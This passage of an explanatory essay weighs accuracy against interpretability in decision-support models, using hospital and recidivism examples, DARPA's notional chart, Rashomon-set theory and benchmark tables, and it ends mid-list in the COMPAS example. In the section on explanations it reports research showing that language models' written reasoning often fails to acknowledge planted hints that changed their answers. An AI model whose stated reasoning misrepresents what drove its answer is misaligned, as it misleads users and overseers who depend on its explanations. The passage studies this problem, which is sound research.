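# Accuracy and interpretability in decision-support models: the trade-off, and when interpretability should give way

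## What accuracy, interpretability and decision support mean

A predictive model uses the recorded facts about a case to predict something not yet known, such as whether a patient will get worse or a borrower will repay. People who build these models want the predictions to be right, and often also want someone to be able to follow how the model reached them. These two goals sometimes conflict, and the conflict is usually called the accuracy–interpretability trade-off. It is hardest to think about when the model only gives advice and a person, such as a doctor or a judge, makes the decision.

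A hypothetical hospital wants early warning of which patients are about to deteriorate, and it can buy one of two models. The first is a short points score. A nurse adds points for signs such as fast breathing and low blood pressure, and the score gives a warning if the total reaches a set threshold. The second is a black box, whose calculation nobody on the ward could follow. The score is right for 80.7% of patients and the black box for 84.1%. Without either model, the hospital's doctors are right for 76.0%.

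### Accuracy

The hospital's percentages are figures for predictive accuracy, which means how often, or how closely, a model's predictions match the truth on cases that played no part in its training. The restriction to new cases matters because a model with enough adjustable parts can match its training cases almost perfectly by fitting their accidents, and that is no help with the next patient. Two philosophers, Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, describe the standard remedy: keep some data back, let the trained model predict it, and compare the predictions with what happened. The general measure is the average loss over the $n$ cases kept back,

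$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the information about case $i$, $h(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, $y_i$ is the true outcome and $\ell$ is the penalty for the distance between them. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one, accuracy is simply $1 - \hat{L}$, and the hospital is comparing an average loss of 0.193 with one of 0.159.

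Accuracy in this sense is separate from calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk do deteriorate. Two models that warn about exactly the same patients have the same accuracy even if one gives all of those patients a 60% risk and the other gives them all 99%, but at most one of the models can be well calibrated. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm errors do. The black box's 159 mistakes per 1,000 could all be false alarms or all be missed patients, and its accuracy would be 84.1% in both cases.

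### Interpretability

An interpretable model is one whose builders have restricted its form so that a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output. Rudin (2018) gives a similar definition in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, but warns that no definition can suit every field, because what people can follow varies between fields. One common restriction is to allow only a few variables. A much lighter one is to require that the predicted risk never falls as a particular input rises.

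Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, so even a simple function can be one. COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because it is proprietary. The hospital's points score would become one if the vendor hid the points.

The word "follow" in that definition is still vague. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished several meanings. Under the strictest, simulatability, a person can take a patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The points score meets this standard, as does a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions ending in a prediction.

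No type of model is automatically interpretable, though. Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The difficulty of a tree also depends on whether a person has to trace one path or read the whole tree. With six levels of yes-or-no questions, any one patient needs at most six answers, but the whole tree can have 64 endpoints. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited ordinary decision trees to six levels when comparing sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets.

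A looser sense, decomposability, asks only that each part of the model make sense by itself. The explainable boosting machine is a good example. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, roughly

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{breathing rate}) + \dots$$

sometimes with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. Nobody would want to compute this by hand at a bedside, but a doctor can look at the age curve and ask whether it is plausible. Two cautions from Lipton apply here. The inputs themselves have to mean something to the reader, which rules out models that run on heavily engineered features. And the meaning of a part can depend on what else is in the model: the link between vaccination and flu risk can come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A readable curve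 is a true statement about the model, and it may be a poor guide to the patient.

The remaining sense, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. His example is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks had no such guarantee when he wrote. Billa and colleagues have since used the term differently, for models whose route from input to output is fully open, such as k-nearest neighbours, which predicts a patient's outcome from those of the most similar past patients.

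A model can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a hospital could use a points score that any nurse can work through, even though nobody there understands the search procedure that produced it. That would be a problem for whoever has to retrain the score, but probably not for the nurse. Lipton also observes that people have none of these kinds of transparency. The doctors who are right in 76.0% of cases can give reasons for their decisions, but nobody can inspect the process that produced those decisions.

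### Explanations and written reasons

The doctors offer something closer to a post-hoc explanation. For models, this means an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards, commonly a simpler model built to imitate the black box. Rudin argues that such an imitation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, the hospital could use the imitation instead. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and a doctor can't tell which cases those are.

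Matching a model's predictions doesn't make an explanation accurate either. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that this person will be arrested because they are black. That rule would misdescribe the calculation, which never used race. Lipton is more generous to post-hoc methods, arguing that an explanation can be useful without revealing the mechanism. For example, a diagnostic system might show the doctor similar past cases. That seems right, but such explanations offer further hints without making the model any less opaque.

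Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chat assistants, often write pages of step-by-step reasoning before the answer. This reasoning can omit things that changed the answer, although it looks even more like a record of how the model reached it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this by planting hints in 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user already favoured one option, and giving them to twelve models whose parameters are public. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Earlier tests that Young cites had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

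*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses no planted hint, which would make the test artificial. The researchers had small language models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to measure how much that step changed the chance of ending at the same answer. In one geometry solution, two self-checking remarks read almost alike, but only the one that uncovered a sign error changed the chance, raising it from about 52% to about 94%. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed.

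In medicine, too, grading a model's stated reasoning cannot show whether that reasoning caused its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the reasoning can be complete and correct and still not be the cause. Testing this requires an intervention. The review describes one clinical study that did so, in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted reasoning steps one at a time and counted a step as causal only if the prediction changed. Checking that the model repeats its answer is not enough, because consistent answers can come from different reasoning, as *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports from a study using 150 medical licensing questions. The hospital's model would therefore still be a black box if it gave a fluent explanation with each warning.

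### Decision support

A model's prediction can "inform or drive" a decision (Fazelpour, 2024, *Disciplining Deliberation*). It drives the decision when the system acts on it without human involvement, as when software deletes every post it classifies as offensive. The same would be true at the hospital if each warning automatically summoned the emergency team. The decisions would then be as accurate as the model, and the choice between 80.7% and 84.1% would be fairly simple, setting aside the consequences of errors.

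In the other arrangement, decision support, the model advises and a person decides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes intelligence analysts who receive recommendations from an algorithm, weed out its many false alarms and choose which items to pursue. In the hospital, a doctor would see the warning, see the patient and decide. The measure that matters is then team accuracy, which is how often the doctors are right when they have the advice. It could be higher or lower than any of the hospital's three figures, and it depends largely on whether the doctor can combine the advice with what she already knows. Lipton gives the comparison of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, she has little she can weigh against her own knowledge.

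Some systems are advisory only in name. Suppose the hospital's rules leave every decision to the doctors, but the doctors override the black-box model for just 10 patients out of 1,000. Agreement alone cannot explain so few overrides. In the hospital's figures, the model is right for 841 patients and the doctors' own judgments are right for 760. Since only one side can be right when they disagree on a yes-or-no call, they must disagree on at least 81 patients. If the doctors overrode the model for 10, they deferred to it for at least 71. Their final decisions are then nearly the same as the model's, and any argument that relies on the doctors as a check on the model is much weaker.

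### Where the idea of a conflict came from

Statisticians were discussing the trade-off well before the current wave of AI. Fazelpour traces the discussion to Plate in 1999. Plate observed that a flexible model becomes much easier to interpret when its builder makes it additive, so that each input contributes separately, but that this reduces accuracy whenever the inputs interact.

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. To illustrate how easily people can understand a tree, he recalled presenting one about delays in criminal trials to a room of Colorado judges. One branch singled out a slow district, and as the judges left, he heard one say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave random forests,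 which combine the votes of perhaps a hundred varied trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Breiman based the prediction grades on tests with ten data sets, in which the forest always made fewer errors than the single tree. The margin varied. The forest's error rate was 3.4% against the tree's 12.4% at recognising letters, but 24.2% against 25.3% at predicting diabetes. The single trees all came from CART, a method Breiman had helped to invent in 1984. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objected that CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best one, so its failure to find an accurate small tree does not show that none existed. Breiman's results are therefore good evidence about forests and CART, but weaker evidence about interpretable models in general.

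The picture most people now have in mind came from DARPA. In its call for proposals of 10 August 2016, the agency asserted "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It described deep learning (neural networks of many layers) as the most accurate and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the reverse. The next day the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), presented the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to prospective applicants. They included a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal, on which familiar techniques run from neural networks at the top left to decision trees at the bottom right. The presentation was meant to recruit researchers who would improve on this trade-off.

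The chart is an illustration. Its axes have no numbers, and the positions of the techniques aren't based on any data set or experiment. DARPA's staff never hid this. The slides label the chart "notional", and Gunning and Aha's 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, calls it "a notional graph". Later slides by DARPA's Matt Turek, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, keep the label. In the 2019 article, however, the word appears in the paragraph beside the graph instead of on it, so anyone copying the image would leave it out.

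Rudin had made the complaint a year earlier, writing that the chart "was not generated by any data" and asking what experiment could have produced it. The chart seems to show several algorithms running on one fixed data set. In practice, she argued, analysts look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can read. She also doubted that anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Comparisons on real data are therefore needed to establish whether interpretable models lose accuracy, and how much, though these objections don't prove that the slope in the chart is wrong.

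## What it means for accuracy and interpretability to conflict

Testing whether accuracy and interpretability conflict requires a definition of conflict that real data could fail to meet. The usual definition treats interpretability as a restriction on the models that builders may choose. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) proposed this definition in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* as a way to study the conflict without first agreeing on what interpretability is. Fazelpour later stated it in terms of three sets of models.

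### Three sets of models

The largest set, $\mathcal{H}$, contains every model the builders are willing to consider. One of these, $h^*$, has the lowest error. The set of accurate models contains $h^*$ and every other model that comes close enough to it, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ fixes what counts as close enough:

$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \hat{L}(h^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

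The last set, $\mathcal{H}_I$, contains the models that somebody has judged interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues don't specify a standard for this judgment. They require only that a person can sort the candidates into interpretable and not interpretable, for a given task and audience, without consulting the training data.

A restricted set can never contain a better model than the full set, because every model in it is in the full set too:

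$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} \hat{L}(h) \;\ge\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{L}(h)$$

The inequality holds for any restriction on the models, so it isn't specific to interpretability. Its two sides can also be equal. A trade-off exists only if no model is both accurate and interpretable, that is, if $\mathcal{H}_A \cap \mathcal{H}_I = \varnothing$. The left side minus the right is the error added by requiring interpretability, which is the error of the best interpretable model minus the lowest error of any model.

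For example, a clinic might have four candidate models. Two are black boxes, one is a small decision tree, and one is a rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a person checks in order.

| Model | Interpretable? | Error | Within 1 point of the best? | Within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box A | No | 10.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Black box B | No | 10.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Rule list | Yes | 10.8% | Yes | No |
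| Small tree | Yes | 12.1% | No | No |

For these models, whether there is a trade-off depends only on the chosen tolerance. The rule list is 0.8 points behind the best model, so with a tolerance of 1 point it counts as accurate and there is no trade-off. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, only the black boxes count as accurate, and choosing the rule list means giving up 0.8 points of accuracy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% as a typical tolerance, and at 3 points even the small tree would count as accurate.

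Reporting how much accuracy the interpretable model loses is therefore more informative than reporting only whether a trade-off exists. A loss of 0.8 percentage points means 8 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients, which a clinic can weigh, though Fazelpour stresses that it doesn't necessarily mean 8 more wrong decisions. The error rates are also estimates. On 1,000 test cases, an error rate near 10% has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a measured gap of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance unless the two models mostly go wrong on the same patients.

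### The best model and the one that training finds

The inequality compares the best models in two sets. In practice the clinic gets whatever model training produces from a limited number of cases. Dziugaite and colleagues split that model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error of the trained model} = \underbrace{\text{lowest error in its set}}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\text{distance from that lowest error}}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

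Restricting the set of models to interpretable ones can never reduce the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit noise in the training data. Suppose the best possible black box would err on 8% of cases, but training on 500 patients produces one that errs on 12%. The best possible small tree would err on 9%, and training on the same patients produces one that errs on 10%. Of the two trained models, the tree is more accurate. With 500,000 patients, both estimation errors would nearly vanish, and the tree's error rate would be about one percentage point higher than the black box's. So a trade-off can be absent in a small hospital's data and appear when several hospitals pool their records.

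Searching for an interpretable model can also take more computing. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules like "warn if (A and B), or (C and not D), or (E and F)". Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can always find an accurate rule of this form, even when one exists, unless a widely doubted conjecture is true. The same rule can also be written as a long list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three things to hold, and a computer can learn it efficiently in that form. But with 100 inputs there are up to 8 million possible conditions, so the list may be unreadable. The two forms make identical predictions, so the clinic loses only readability by using the list.

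That result is about the worst case. Rudin reports that programs now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets, and can list every good one. If such a program finds no accurate small tree, that is much better evidence of a trade-off than CART's failure to find one.

### How the price depends on the definition

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) treats interpretability as a matter of degree and calculates the lowest error available at each level. It bases its measure of interpretability on how people usually read models, which is one piece at a time, such as a coefficient in a linear model or a split in a tree. In the simplest version of this measure, a model is more interpretable if it takes fewer steps to build up.

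In the paper's toy example, models predict a child's age from height and weight. With no inputs, the average squared error is 2.04. The best model with one input has an error of 0.42, and the best with two has 0.25. If interpretability just means having few inputs, making the model more interpretable by using one input instead of two raises the error by 0.17.

The best two-input model is odd to read, however, because its coefficient for weight is negative, although heavier children are generally older. Someone who read that coefficient first and stopped there would have a model with an error of 4.74, far worse than no model. Readers might reasonably want each step to be the best available improvement on the one before. Under that requirement, the lowest error after two steps is 0.39, an increase of 0.14. The data and the number of inputs are the same, so the increase comes from a different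 view of what makes a model easy to follow.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people describe the same crimes in incompatible ways. Researchers now often call the set of accurate models the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) explored the intuition that a large Rashomon set probably contains at least one simple model in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*.

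Semenova and colleagues proved one version of this by treating the simple models as a random sample of all the models. If a builder considers 100,000 models and 1% of them are accurate, a random sample of 526 gives at least a 99% chance that the best model in the sample does about as well as the best of the 100,000. If only 0.1% are accurate, the sample has to contain 5,156. In practice, simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can check how many models are truly accurate either, since that depends on cases nobody has seen.

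Another of their theorems does not rely on random sampling. It assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model that gives similar predictions, and that similar predictions have similar errors. If the set of accurate models is large enough to contain several separate clusters of similar models, each cluster contains a simple one. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. A larger set helps because the simple models don't have to imitate the complex ones as precisely.

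A team can run several standard methods on its data. If they all perform about equally well, many accurate models probably exist, and it is worth searching for an interpretable one.

This left open why the set is so often large in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, proposed that the cause is noise, meaning that the outcome is partly random even given everything in the data. Whether someone commits another crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, for example, and no model can see that in advance. The argument has four steps:

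1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model errs on 10% of cases and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. With more variable errors, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models, and they switch to a simpler class of models that does better on new cases.
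4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one, so an even simpler model may do about as well.

Semenova and colleagues proved the first step for several kinds of noise. For the second, they proved an upper limit on the gap between training error and true error that grows with the variance. A higher limit makes a larger gap plausible but doesn't guarantee one. They simulated the third step, which is about what sensible analysts do, and found that the tree depth that performed best in testing fell as they added noise to four data sets. They proved the fourth step only for full decision trees with yes-or-no inputs, under two assumptions about the data, but they observed the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 data sets. When they added noise directly to 12 data sets, the number of accurate trees rose on average. They describe the link between noise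 and large sets of accurate models as "mostly supported by experiments".

The fourth step compares each model only with the best one in its own class, so a class of very crude models could pass easily if all of them were equally bad. Only the analyst's test in the third step connects the simple class to the complex one, and its result is a fact about particular data sets. The theory is a good explanation of why simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. But the paper's conclusion calls it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in high-stakes fields, and the theorems don't show that this premise is false.

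The theory also barely covers problems without noise. Rudin's example is recognising objects in photographs. A photograph that contains a chair will always contain a chair, and complex neural networks dominate tasks of this kind. She accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Some outcomes predicted from images are very noisy, however, such as death within five years predicted from a chest X-ray, so the difference isn't simply between tables and images.

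A large set of accurate models makes it harder to learn about the world from any one of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set, and that another training run could have produced an equally good model that works differently. The same problem affects models that people can read. Two analysts could each find a rule list with 10.8% error and reach different conclusions about which symptoms matter.

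### Why there is no general proof

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. They contrast this with research on fairness, where a theorem shows that certain statistical criteria of fairness are incompatible. Such a proof is possible because each of those criteria has a formula. Accuracy has a formula too, but interpretability is vague and varies with the context.

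A proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict must first specify which models count as interpretable, and its result applies only to those models. Suppose a panel has 20 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a lamp that lights when an odd number of them are on. A decision tree that checks fewer than 20 switches is right only half the time, because any unchecked switch could change the answer. A tree that checks all 20 has more than a million endpoints. This proves a severe trade-off for small trees, but not for interpretable models in general, because anyone can follow the rule "count the switches that are on and see whether the number is odd", which is always right.

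The set-based definition works once a hospital has specified which models its own staff can follow, although it doesn't give a law that holds for every hospital. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as some philosophers do, that it makes no sense to talk about a trade-off until somebody clarifies the concept.

### When the choice is hard

Grote and Buchholz argue that a real trade-off must meet two conditions. The two aims must be impossible to satisfy together, and the choice between them must be hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respect. The first condition corresponds roughly to the sets not overlapping. The second is a useful addition, because the set-based definition would count a trade-off even where nobody had any use for the interpretable model.

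Grote and Buchholz use these conditions to look for ways to avoid or resolve the conflict. Sometimes accuracy and interpretability don't really conflict. Their example is the court risk score COMPAS, whose accuracy Rudin matched with three rules based on age and past crimes. In other cases the two aims do conflict, but the choice is easy. AlphaFold, a neural network system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is opaque, and scientists would like to understand how proteins fold as well as predict the result. But they are nowhere near understanding it, and they can treat each prediction as a hypothesis to check by experiment. Grote and Buchholz argue that accuracy clearly comes first here for now.

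Grote and Buchholz also discuss a neural network that reads mammograms by comparing parts of an image with typical examples it has learned. It comes close to the best accuracy while giving doctors reasons they can examine. They admit that this changes the meaning of interpretability somewhat, since the model is still a deep neural network and is interpretable because of the medical knowledge its designers built in.

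### Whether the choice takes moral judgement

Many philosophers think that settling the trade-off requires moral judgements. They draw on Rudner's (1953) argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) extends this to machine learning, arguing that the choices made in designing a system to predict reoffending reflect values in much the same way as human decisions do. One of those choices is how to balance accuracy and interpretability. In the clinic's case, someone has to make a judgement, which can't be settled by measurement, about whether 8 more errors per 1,000 patients are worse than using a model whose mistakes doctors may be unable to spot.

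Grote and Buchholz reply that for some tasks no such judgement is needed. If the people involved specify clearly what the model is for and where they will use it, either an interpretable model is accurate enough or one aim clearly matters more. They can then settle the matter on epistemic grounds, that is, by considering what helps them get at the truth.

One objection is that specifying the task already involves values. Grote and Buchholz themselves report that the first choice on Biddle's list is how to turn a practical problem into one that a model can solve. Rudin's rules, for example, match COMPAS's accuracy at predicting *rearrest*, but arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Whether a court should treat rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending is partly a moral question, and someone has to answer it before comparing the models.

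The weight given to different errors raises the same problem. Suppose black box A's 100 errors per 1,000 patients are 20 false alarms and 80 missed illnesses, while the rule list's 108 errors are 90 false alarms and 18 missed illnesses. If every error counts equally, the black box is better. If a missed illness counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the black box has a weighted error total of 820 and the rule list 270, so choosing the interpretable model no longer means accepting worse performance. Retraining the black box with the new weights might restore its lead, but the builders would have to choose the weights first.

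The objection fails when an interpretable model makes no more errors of any kind than the black box, because no choice of weights or tolerance can then create a trade-off between them. It also largely fails for AlphaFold, because experiments can catch a wrong prediction and the loss is then mostly laboratory time. It does hold for the mammography network, which only comes *close* to the best accuracy. Somebody has to decide how many missed tumours "close" may include, and that choice of tolerance is a moral one.

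So Grote and Buchholz are right about a narrower claim than the one they seem to make. Once people have chosen the outcome, the weights and the tolerance, whether any interpretable model is accurate enough is a factual question that further moral argument can't answer. They never claim that models are free of values, and they accept that some cases may have no purely epistemic solution. Because the answer depends on the tolerance, it is important that people choose it before they see the results. A team that waited could decide whether the clinic faced a trade-off by picking 1 point or 0.5 points.

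## How much accuracy interpretable models lose in practice

How much accuracy interpretable models lose depends mostly on the kind of data. On tables whose columns have plain meanings, such as age or number of past arrests, the best interpretable models are usually within one or two percentage points of boosted trees, which were long the strongest black-box models for such data. They are usually three or four points behind the newest neural networks. On images, the most successful interpretable designs are interpretable only in a weaker sense. On open-ended questions in ordinary language, no model that a person can follow comes close to the accuracy of a current language model.

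### How the main interpretable models work

The explainable boosting machine is a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. It builds these curves from very small decision trees. The program fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only one input, such as age, adds a fraction of that tree's correction to the model, and moves on to the next input. It repeats this cycle many times, and the sum of all the age trees is the age curve. The program then looks for pairs of inputs that together reduce the remaining error, and adds a term for each of the most useful pairs. A doctor can read each of these terms as a coloured grid. The standard version can't represent a pattern that depends on three inputs at once.

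An optimal sparse tree is a small decision tree that a program has proved to be the best of its kind. Older methods such as CART choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never go back. The newer programs look for the tree $T$ with the lowest value of

$$\hat{L}(T) + \lambda \times (\text{number of endpoints in } T)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of an extra endpoint. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an endpoint has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth having. The program avoids checking every tree by calculating the best score that any tree with a given beginning could reach. If that is worse than a tree it has already found, it discards all of them together. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, are less optimistic than Rudin about speed, and describe the search as costly on large data sets.

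A points score is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so that a nurse can add them up. Traditionally, people make one by fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights. Rounding can substantially reduce accuracy, because a weight of 0.4 becomes 0, which removes the input from the model, and a weight of 0.6 becomes 1. Newer methods avoid this by searching directly for the best whole-number weights.

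### Tables of named features

Billa and colleagues compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression data sets, where the outcome is a quantity, and seven on 79 classification data sets, where it is one of two categories. In regression they found a stable ranking, led by explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. They could also predict fairly reliably from a data set's measurable properties which of two methods would do better.

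The classification results showed no stable ranking of methods, and the same properties gave no useful guidance. A hospital that wants a yes-or-no warning therefore has to try several interpretable methods on its own data. This may take a long time, because the methods that search for sparse models took much longer to train.

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models, including black boxes, on twenty data sets. They tuned all the models extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

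Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a review of 143 older papers that had tried both additive models and neural networks on the same data, 430 data sets in all. The papers reported that neural networks did better on 27% of the data sets and additive models on 19%, with no clear verdict on most of the rest. When Doohan and colleagues analysed the reported scores directly, neither kind of model was consistently better, though neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more inputs.

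However, the neural networks in that review were weak by current standards. Among the data sets for which the papers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% involved a network with just one. The search for papers also ended in November 2024, before most of the work on tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on an enormous number of tables. TabPFN, the best known, was trained on synthetic tables. A user gives it a hospital's records of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's record, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training.

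*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares all these kinds of model on four collections of classification data sets. The figures below are average accuracies. CatBoost is a leading program for boosted trees, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model.

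| Collection | Data sets | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

With every data set weighted equally, the explainable boosting machine was about 1.1 points less accurate than CatBoost and about 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2. The second gap is nearly the same as the one between the two models in the hospital example. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, was about 8.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, so switching from a traditional linear model to a modern additive one can recover most of the lost accuracy.

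With a tolerance of 1–3%, the boosting machine would usually count as accurate enough compared with boosted trees. Compared with TabICLv2, its average accuracy would fall more than 3 points short in two of the four collections. Whether a hospital faces a trade-off on this kind of data may now depend on whether it is willing to consider a tabular foundation model.

These averages slightly misstate the accuracy lost to interpretability, which is the gap between the best interpretable model and the best model of any kind. If no interpretable method is reliably the best in classification, as Billa and colleagues found, the best of several will sometimes beat the boosting machine, and the true loss will be smaller than the table suggests. The foundation models have also improved. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a version using extra computation beat every model outside the TabPFN family by more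 than 200 Elo points on the TabArena benchmark. A successor, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), rates higher still. A 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four, but Elo ignores the size of each win, so the difference in accuracy could be very small.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost on 14 data sets about loan defaults, and TabPFN-3 had the higher AUC on 13. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

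The gap seems to be wider when the outcome is a quantity. On 119 regression data sets, Eisenberg and colleagues measured each model's typical error as a fraction of the outcome's spread. The explainable boosting machine's error was 0.601, about 12% larger than CatBoost's (0.537) and 25% larger than TabICLv2's (0.479).

### Where the gap is large

Even when a simple model loses only a few points on average, it can fail badly on some data sets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) gives several examples. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the cases in each category with fewer false alarms. Rare categories count as much as common ones. XGBoost is another program for boosted trees.

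| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

The linear model nearly matches XGBoost on credit risk. It does very poorly on car ratings, but a decision tree does well there. The car labels come from a fixed set of rules, so they contain no noise, and a tree can reproduce much of what the rules do. The gesture data are the worst case, because neither interpretable model comes close to XGBoost. Elhadri and colleagues did not test an explainable boosting machine, which might have narrowed the gap.

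The pattern fits the previous section's argument that noise favours simple models. Whether a borrower defaults depends on events that no application form records. The type of forest on a patch of land depends much more on its height, slope and soil, and on how these combine, which a flexible model can learn.

Elhadri and colleagues' own model nearly matches XGBoost on gestures, scoring 0.634. It is a neural network whose internal features they translate into short rules, and its prediction is a weighted sum of those features. They describe it as fully interpretable, but an average prediction on the forest data uses 115 active features. Each rule has only about two conditions, but 115 rules are too many for a person to realistically read to check one prediction.

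Citing experiments with human readers, Soegeng and colleagues assume that people can't understand a set of rules that is too long, and they set the limit at a complexity of 50. Their method learns rules with a neural network and then converts them exactly into logical formulas. It produced a model with a complexity of 15 and an AUC of 0.91 on a heart disease data set. They report results competitive with TabM, a strong neural network without pretraining, across 28 data sets. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells the method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

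### The recidivism case

The best-known example of an interpretable model that loses no accuracy comes from the American courts. Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells COMPAS, which can turn more than a hundred facts about a defendant into a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, matched them with arrest records for the next two years, and published the data. This let outsiders test how well COMPAS predicted without seeing how it worked.

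Rudin and several collaborators gave the data to a program that searches for the best short rule list. In the resulting list, which Rudin prints in full, a person is predicted to be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

1. He is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences.
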